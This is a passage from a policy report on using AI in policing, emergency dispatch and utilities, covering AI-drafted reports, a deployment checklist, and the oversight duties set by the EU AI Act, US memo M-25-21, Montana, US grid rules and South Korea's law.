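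AI can also draft incident reports, for example from the audio of an officer's body camera. Officers and ambulance crews spend much of their shifts on paperwork, so even a modest time saving would be welcome, but its size depends on how carefully they check the draft. Suppose AI cuts the time to write a report from 30 minutes to 12. An officer who signs the draft unchecked saves 18 minutes, but spending 10 minutes checking it against the recording reduces the saving to 8. A manager who rewards speed will therefore encourage officers to skip the check.

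Police forces also have to decide whether to keep the software's first draft. If only the final version survives, a court can't tell whether the words "he reached for his waistband" came from the officer or the software. One objection is that an unfinished draft isn't the officer's statement, and that lawyers could make too much of trivial corrections. Forces can meet much of that objection by labelling the draft as the software's work and keeping it with the recording. In the West Midlands case, the officer who spoke to the Dutch police turned his handwritten notes into an email and then threw them away, so Cooke could not establish exactly what the Dutch had said.

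A draft may also influence the officer's memory. For serious incidents, the officer could record a short account before reading the draft, just as it is better for a reviewer to form a judgement before seeing the AI's.

### Questions to answer before use

A police chief or dispatch manager should be able to answer these questions before a tool goes into service:

1. What should staff do differently because of the tool, and how will we measure whether they do it?
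2. How many false alerts will each person get in a shift, and what could happen to a member of the public if we act on one?
3. What can staff check in the time they have, using something other than the tool's own output?
4. Who can send officers or an ambulance because of an alert, and will a cancellation reach every one of them before anyone sets off?
5. How does a caller get past the AI to a person, and how long did it take in our last test?
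6. Which recordings and records will the vendor receive, which of its employees can see them, and do the rules on criminal and medical records allow it?
7. If a court or a parliamentary committee asks where a sentence in one of our reports came from, can we show the source and say whether AI wrote it?
8. Do staff know when the tool is not working, and have they recently done a full shift without it?
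9. Which result would make us stop using the tool, and who on the night shift can switch it off?

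## Which precautions the law requires

Whether a police chief or utility manager has to answer such questions depends on where they work and what the AI does. Most of the precautions in the government guidance are only advice, which an operator can ignore without a penalty, though after an accident a court might ask why it did. A procurement condition binds a vendor that wants a government contract, and a vendor that breaks it can lose the contract. A legal duty applies whatever the contract says, and a regulator or court can enforce it.

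US agencies can set conditions on AI through the contracts they sign. Under White House rules from December 2025, they must require truthfulness and political neutrality in new LLM contracts and be able to end a contract if the vendor refuses to correct a breach. The Pentagon issued contract templates for these rules on 20 October 2026, according to The Vanguard USA's *Pentagon issues AI contract templates for unbiased LLM rules*. The rules have little to do with physical safety, but an agency could require an off switch in the same way.

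### Infrastructure under the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act, in force since August 2024, places its heaviest duties on "high-risk" AI. The list of high-risk uses in Annex III of the Act, as reproduced in Statewatch's *Annex I*, includes AI intended as a safety component in running critical digital infrastructure or road traffic, or in supplying water, gas, heating or electricity.

Under the European Commission's draft guidelines, the operator must also be a "critical entity", designated by national authorities under a separate EU law on resilience, according to McCann FitzGerald's *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight*. The same AI is outside this category if an undesignated utility uses it.

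A safety component directly protects the infrastructure from physical damage that could hurt people or property. AI that only improves efficiency does not count, and neither does AI used solely for cybersecurity. The European Commission's *Critical Infrastructure* page gives these examples:

| Sector | High-risk | Not high-risk |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Water | A pressure sensor; predicting sewage overflows that affect drinking water | No example |
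| Gas | No example | Predicting pipeline maintenance while separate safety systems keep working |
| Heating | No example | Patrol robots that detect problems but cannot act on them |
| Electricity | Guarding a site's perimeter; detecting anomalies to support decisions about grid stability or shutdowns | Forecasting demand; warning operators of likely outages |
| Road traffic | Adjusting traffic lights; recognising heavy objects on weak bridges | Analysing traffic flow without changing any signals |
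| Digital infrastructure | Controlling fire alarms in a cloud computing centre | Predicting network load |

Demand forecasts like ERCOT's would therefore fall outside the category if a European grid operator used them. Other cases, such as anomaly detection, are harder to classify. The Commission treats it as high-risk when it supports decisions about critical grid functions but not when it gives a human operator something to check, and a control room could describe the same software either way.

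Cuatrecasas' *Draft guidelines AI systems* points out that human involvement does not rule out high-risk status. Yet the Commission excludes several grid tools partly because they only inform an operator. The difference seems to be whether the service depends on the AI for protection. A tool that predicts bearing failures is probably not high-risk while technicians continue their routine inspections. If the utility drops those inspections, it can no longer claim that the tool is one precaution among several.

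According to SRD Rechtsanwälte's *High-Risk AI under the EU AI Act*, AI can also qualify as a safety component if its failure would endanger health, safety or property, even if nobody intended it for safety. But the Commission excludes AI that forecasts grid imbalances because it sees no direct link between a bad forecast and the harm, even though it accepts that a bad forecast could affect the electricity supply.

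The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on high-risk AI* (2026), published on 19 May 2026, are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means. An operator whose system is near the boundary between high-risk and other systems should record why it classified the system as it did, and review the decision when the system's use changes.

### Start dates and fines

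The duties for Annex III systems were due to begin on 2 August 2026. An amendment that took effect six days earlier moved the date to 2 December 2027, the National Law Review reports. High-risk AI built into products, such as medical devices, has until 2 August 2028, according to Leaseurope's *New application dates high risk AI system rules*.

McCann FitzGerald notes that AI already in use before 2 December 2027 is exempt from the new duties unless its design changes significantly. But if public authorities use it, it must comply by 2 August 2030. A private water company could install a high-risk system in November 2027 and run it for years without meeting the new duties, but if it installed the same system a month later, it would have to comply at once. Whether a city-owned utility counts as a public authority may depend on how the city has set it up.

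Under Article 99, breaking the main duties for high-risk AI can bring a fine of up to €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized companies, the limit is the lower of the two. Each member state decides to what extent public bodies can be fined, so a police force or city water department might face no fine at all.

### Emergency calls and police work

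According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *AI Act Documents*, Annex III also covers AI that evaluates and classifies emergency calls, dispatches police, firefighters or ambulances, sets their priority, or triages emergency patients. This category does not depend on a critical-entity designation. It probably includes tools like Copenhagen's cardiac arrest model, which evaluates live calls, even though a dispatcher decides what to do. It is less clear whether the category includes an assistant that answers only administrative calls, but if the assistant decides which callers sound urgent enough to transfer, that is close to triage.

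Police uses on the list include assessing someone's risk of becoming a victim of crime, lie detection and judging the reliability of evidence. The European Commission's *Law Enforcement* page gives the example of software that assesses domestic violence risk from police reports and victims' statements. Software that judges a suspect's credibility from facial expressions is also high-risk, but the Commission excludes tools that monitor officers' fatigue to protect their health and safety.

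The Act bans some police uses of AI. Since February 2025, it has barred police from identifying people by their faces in real time in public places, except for a few purposes such as finding a missing person or preventing an imminent attack. The fine for breaking a ban can reach €35 million or 7 per cent of turnover.

An office chatbot that helps draft a police briefing does not clearly fit any of these categories. If a European force made the same mistake as West Midlands Police and reported an invented football match, the high-risk rules might not apply, even though the report could affect thousands of people.

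### Human oversight under Articles 14 and 26

Article 14 requires developers to design high-risk AI so that people can oversee it effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, notice malfunctions, interpret its output, decide not to use the system and stop it safely. The article also names automation bias and requires the system to help overseers stay aware of it.

Awareness offers little protection if it only comes from an on-screen warning. In Skitka's experiments, a printed reminder to verify the computer's instructions did not measurably reduce errors. Article 14 requires effective oversight, so a developer that relied on a warning could have trouble showing that it complied. A test of whether operators catch planted errors would be much better evidence.

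For remote biometric identification, such as searching camera footage for a face, at least two trained people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. EU or national lawmakers can waive this for police, border, migration and asylum work if they consider the check disproportionate, and that work includes many of the cases in which a wrong match could lead to an arrest. Even when the check applies, both people could mistake an innocent person for the suspect if the two look very alike.

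Article 26 places duties on whoever uses the AI in their work, called the deployer. A utility or emergency service must:

- follow the developer's instructions and assign oversight to people with the training, authority and support to do it;
- make sure the input data suits the purpose, as far as it controls that data;
- monitor the system, and stop using it and tell the developer and the authorities if it may be dangerous;
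- keep the logs it controls for at least six months;
- tell workers before using the system in their workplace.

These duties could help in cases like that of the chlorine tool that went wrong when the utility changed reservoirs. If the tool counted as high-risk, the utility would have to ask whether data from the old reservoir still suited the tool's purpose. The duty to monitor the tool would also give managers a legal reason to keep comparing its estimates with tap samples.

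Articles 14 and 26 of the EU AI Act are less demanding about working without AI. A water utility may be able to stop an AI system without having a crew that can run the pumps by hand. Other EU laws fill part of this gap, such as the NIS2 Directive, which requires many energy, water and health organisations to manage backups, plan for crises and control access to their systems, whatever software they use.

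### Federal agencies in the United States

*Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (Vought, 2025) sets minimum practices for "high-impact" AI at federal agencies. Russell Vought, the White House budget director, issued it in April 2025 as memorandum M-25-21. It does not bind private utilities or city police, exempts intelligence agencies from the minimum practices, and excludes national security systems.

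AI is high-impact if its output is a principal basis for a decision with a significant effect on rights or safety. Vought presumes this for safety-critical functions of infrastructure, emergency services and traffic control, and for police uses such as identifying suspects or detecting weapons. For these uses, an agency must:

1. test the AI before deployment and write an impact assessment, which someone outside the project reviews and an accountable official signs;
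2. monitor the AI for problems, including changes in the data or the way people use it;
3. train its operators and provide suitable human oversight;
4. add a fail-safe where practicable;
5. give affected people a timely human review and a chance to appeal, where appropriate.

Vought recognises that some safety mechanisms have to act without waiting for approval. The agency still has to decide who will oversee such a mechanism and be accountable for it.

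An agency's chief AI officer can waive a requirement if meeting it would increase overall risk or seriously impede critical operations. The officer must report the waiver to the White House budget office within 30 days, review it every year and publish a summary. Small, short pilots are exempt if the officer certifies them. The agency must still apply the minimum practices to them where practicable, but a live trial could have less protection than the finished system.

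Agencies had until 3 April 2026 to comply or stop using the AI. The memorandum creates no fines and gives the public no new rights. FedScoop asked 28 agencies about the deadline, and a few seemed to have missed it (*AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready*). The Department of Veterans Affairs reported full compliance for 90 high-impact uses after retiring four others or moving them back to an earlier stage. NASA said its one high-impact use had proper safeguards, but its own inventory listed an independent review as unfinished.

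M-25-21 was still in force in late August 2026, when the Office of Personnel Management (OPM) issued advice on applying it to hiring (FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use in federal hiring* (2026)). OPM generally does not regard AI as a principal basis for a decision if an official independently reviews the evidence and the reasoning. If officials only approve the AI's output, the use is high-impact, according to MeriTalk's *OPM Tells Agencies to Expand AI Across Federal Hiring*.

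The distinction is sensible, but it makes a tool's legal status depend on how carefully busy people work. If an agency applied it to a control room, the operator would have to actually read independent instruments, not just have a procedure that required it. Someone would need to check months later whether the operator still did.

### Montana's law and the older grid rules

Montana's *Right to Compute Act* (2025) took effect when the governor signed it on 16 April 2025. If a "critical" AI system wholly or partly controls a critical infrastructure facility, the Act requires the operator to write a reasonable risk management policy that considers NIST's framework or another recognised standard. A plan written under federal requirements also meets this requirement.

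The operator writes this policy after deploying the system, and the Act sets no deadline. It doesn't require the operator to send the policy to a regulator, and it sets no penalty for failing to write one. The Act defines critical AI as AI that makes, or is a substantial factor in making, a "consequential decision", but it doesn't define that term. A change in pump pressure might qualify, but an operator could argue that it doesn't.

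The original bill would have required operators to be able to switch off the AI's control and return to human control within a reasonable time. Legislators removed that requirement, according to MultiState's *Montana is the First State to Guarantee Computational Freedom*. The Act's main purpose is to limit government restrictions on computing, so it may make it harder for a Montana city to add stricter rules.

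In 2024, California required its emergency services office, rather than utilities, to analyse the risks that generative AI poses to the state's infrastructure. California and Utah also require police to disclose when they use AI to help write a report.

US grid operators must follow older rules that apply to AI without mentioning it. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation writes cybersecurity standards for the high-voltage grid, and the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission approves them. Companies that break these standards can face penalties of more than $1 million a day for each violation.

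These standards apply most clearly to equipment whose failure or misuse could affect the grid within 15 minutes. An agent that could open circuit breakers would meet that test, but a tool that searches old manuals would not. The standards don't cover most local distribution networks. Where they do apply, the company must restrict access to the equipment, approve and test changes, and keep recovery plans, depending on how important the site is. These duties support the advice to limit access and prepare for failure, but they were not written to establish whether a model's recommendations are good.

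### South Korea's rule on drinking water

South Korea's AI Basic Act, which took effect on 22 January 2026, covers AI in energy supply, drinking-water production and some criminal investigations. Businesses that develop such AI or offer services that use it must manage its risks, arrange human supervision and keep records of what they have done. The government can order a business to correct a breach and can fine it up to 30 million won (roughly $20,000) if it ignores the order. The government promised not to impose fines for at least the first year.

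The Korean law explicitly covers the production of drinking water, so it applies more clearly to AI that sets a chlorine dose than to AI that adjusts pressure in the pipes. The maximum fine is far smaller than the EU's, and a large utility could easily pay it, so the government's order to correct the problem probably matters more.

### The same pumps under EU and US rules

In the example of the utility that lets AI adjust one district's water pressure, a conventional controller and a relief valve enforce the limits. In the EU, this AI would probably not be classed as high-risk, because its purpose is to save energy and other equipment protects the pipes.

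The answer would change if the utility also used the AI to detect dangerous pressure and stop the pumps. The AI would then have a safety function, like the pressure sensor in the Commission's example. The table assumes that the utility installs the AI in January 2028.

| Who runs the pumps | What the AI rules require | Penalty |
| --- | --- | --- |
| EU critical entity, AI saves energy only | Probably no high-risk duties | None under those rules |
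| EU critical entity, AI also stops the pumps | Human oversight, suitable data, monitoring and logs | Up to €15 million or 3 per cent of turnover, but perhaps nothing for a public body |
| EU utility without critical-entity status | No duties under the infrastructure category | None under that category |
| US federal agency, AI also stops the pumps | Testing, impact assessment, monitoring, oversight and a fail-safe where practicable | The agency must stop using the AI |
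| City utility in Montana | Possibly a risk policy, written after deployment | None in the Act |
| City utility in a US state with no such law | No specific AI duties | Only for breaking other laws |

The two American city utilities still have to supply safe water. Federal law also requires water systems serving more than 3,300 people to assess the risks to their automated systems and update their emergency plans every five years. A regulator could act if the AI's mistakes made the water unsafe, but would have no general reason to ask beforehand whether anyone had tested the AI.

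The EU AI Act gives utilities a good incentive to keep independent safeguards. A utility that leaves protection to a conventional controller and a relief valve may avoid the Act's high-risk duties altogether, and its customers are safer. But the Act would then not require anyone to check that the valve still works, so the utility would depend on its ordinary safety rules and its own maintenance.

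### Whether binding rules would protect small operators better

The best argument for voluntary advice is that agencies can change it quickly. Western cyber agencies published guidance on AI agents in May 2026 and on token shortages in October, and CISA issued its alert about attackers' AI agents in November. The EU's rules have moved much more slowly. The Commission had to publish guidelines on high-risk AI by 2 February 2026, according to Access Now, but even the draft came out more than three months late. Legislators then delayed the duties themselves.

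But binding rules can also adapt. The Commission must review the list of high-risk uses every year and can amend it without a new law (European Commission, 2025). M-25-21 replaced a memorandum that was about a year old. Quick changes can also weaken protection, since a later administration could withdraw M-25-21 just as easily.

Quick advice is of little use to a utility that never acts on it. A water system with one IT employee may not have time to read several guidance documents a year, and it can't make a large vendor accept its contract terms. A legal duty on the vendor would help such a utility most, because every customer, including those too small to negotiate, would get a product with an off switch and clear instructions. Duties on the utility are less helpful unless it also gets money or expert help. Without that support, its one IT employee might do paperwork instead of security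 updates, or the utility might give up a useful tool.

The binding rules don't cover every utility. The EU's infrastructure category leaves out utilities without critical-entity status, and the American planning requirement leaves out water systems that serve 3,300 people or fewer, which make up most of the country's water systems. In 2023 the US Environmental Protection Agency tried to make states check water systems' cybersecurity during routine inspections, but it withdrew the requirement in October after three states and two water associations challenged it in court.

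The federal deadline is modest evidence that requirements change behaviour. Some agencies finished their safeguards or stopped using AI that did not comply, which voluntary guidance might not have achieved. Others reclassified their tools. Outsiders cannot easily tell whether those agencies were correcting a mistake or avoiding the work, so a rule needs someone independent to check such decisions.

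It would make sense to put the precautions least likely to go out of date into law and leave technical methods to guidance, since advice on defending an agent against prompt injection may be out of date within a year. Montana's legislators removed a requirement that people be able to take back control from the AI within a reasonable time. That requirement isn't tied to a particular technology and would be as useful in ten years as it is now. Regulators could apply it to small utilities too, with a simple drill instead of a long report.
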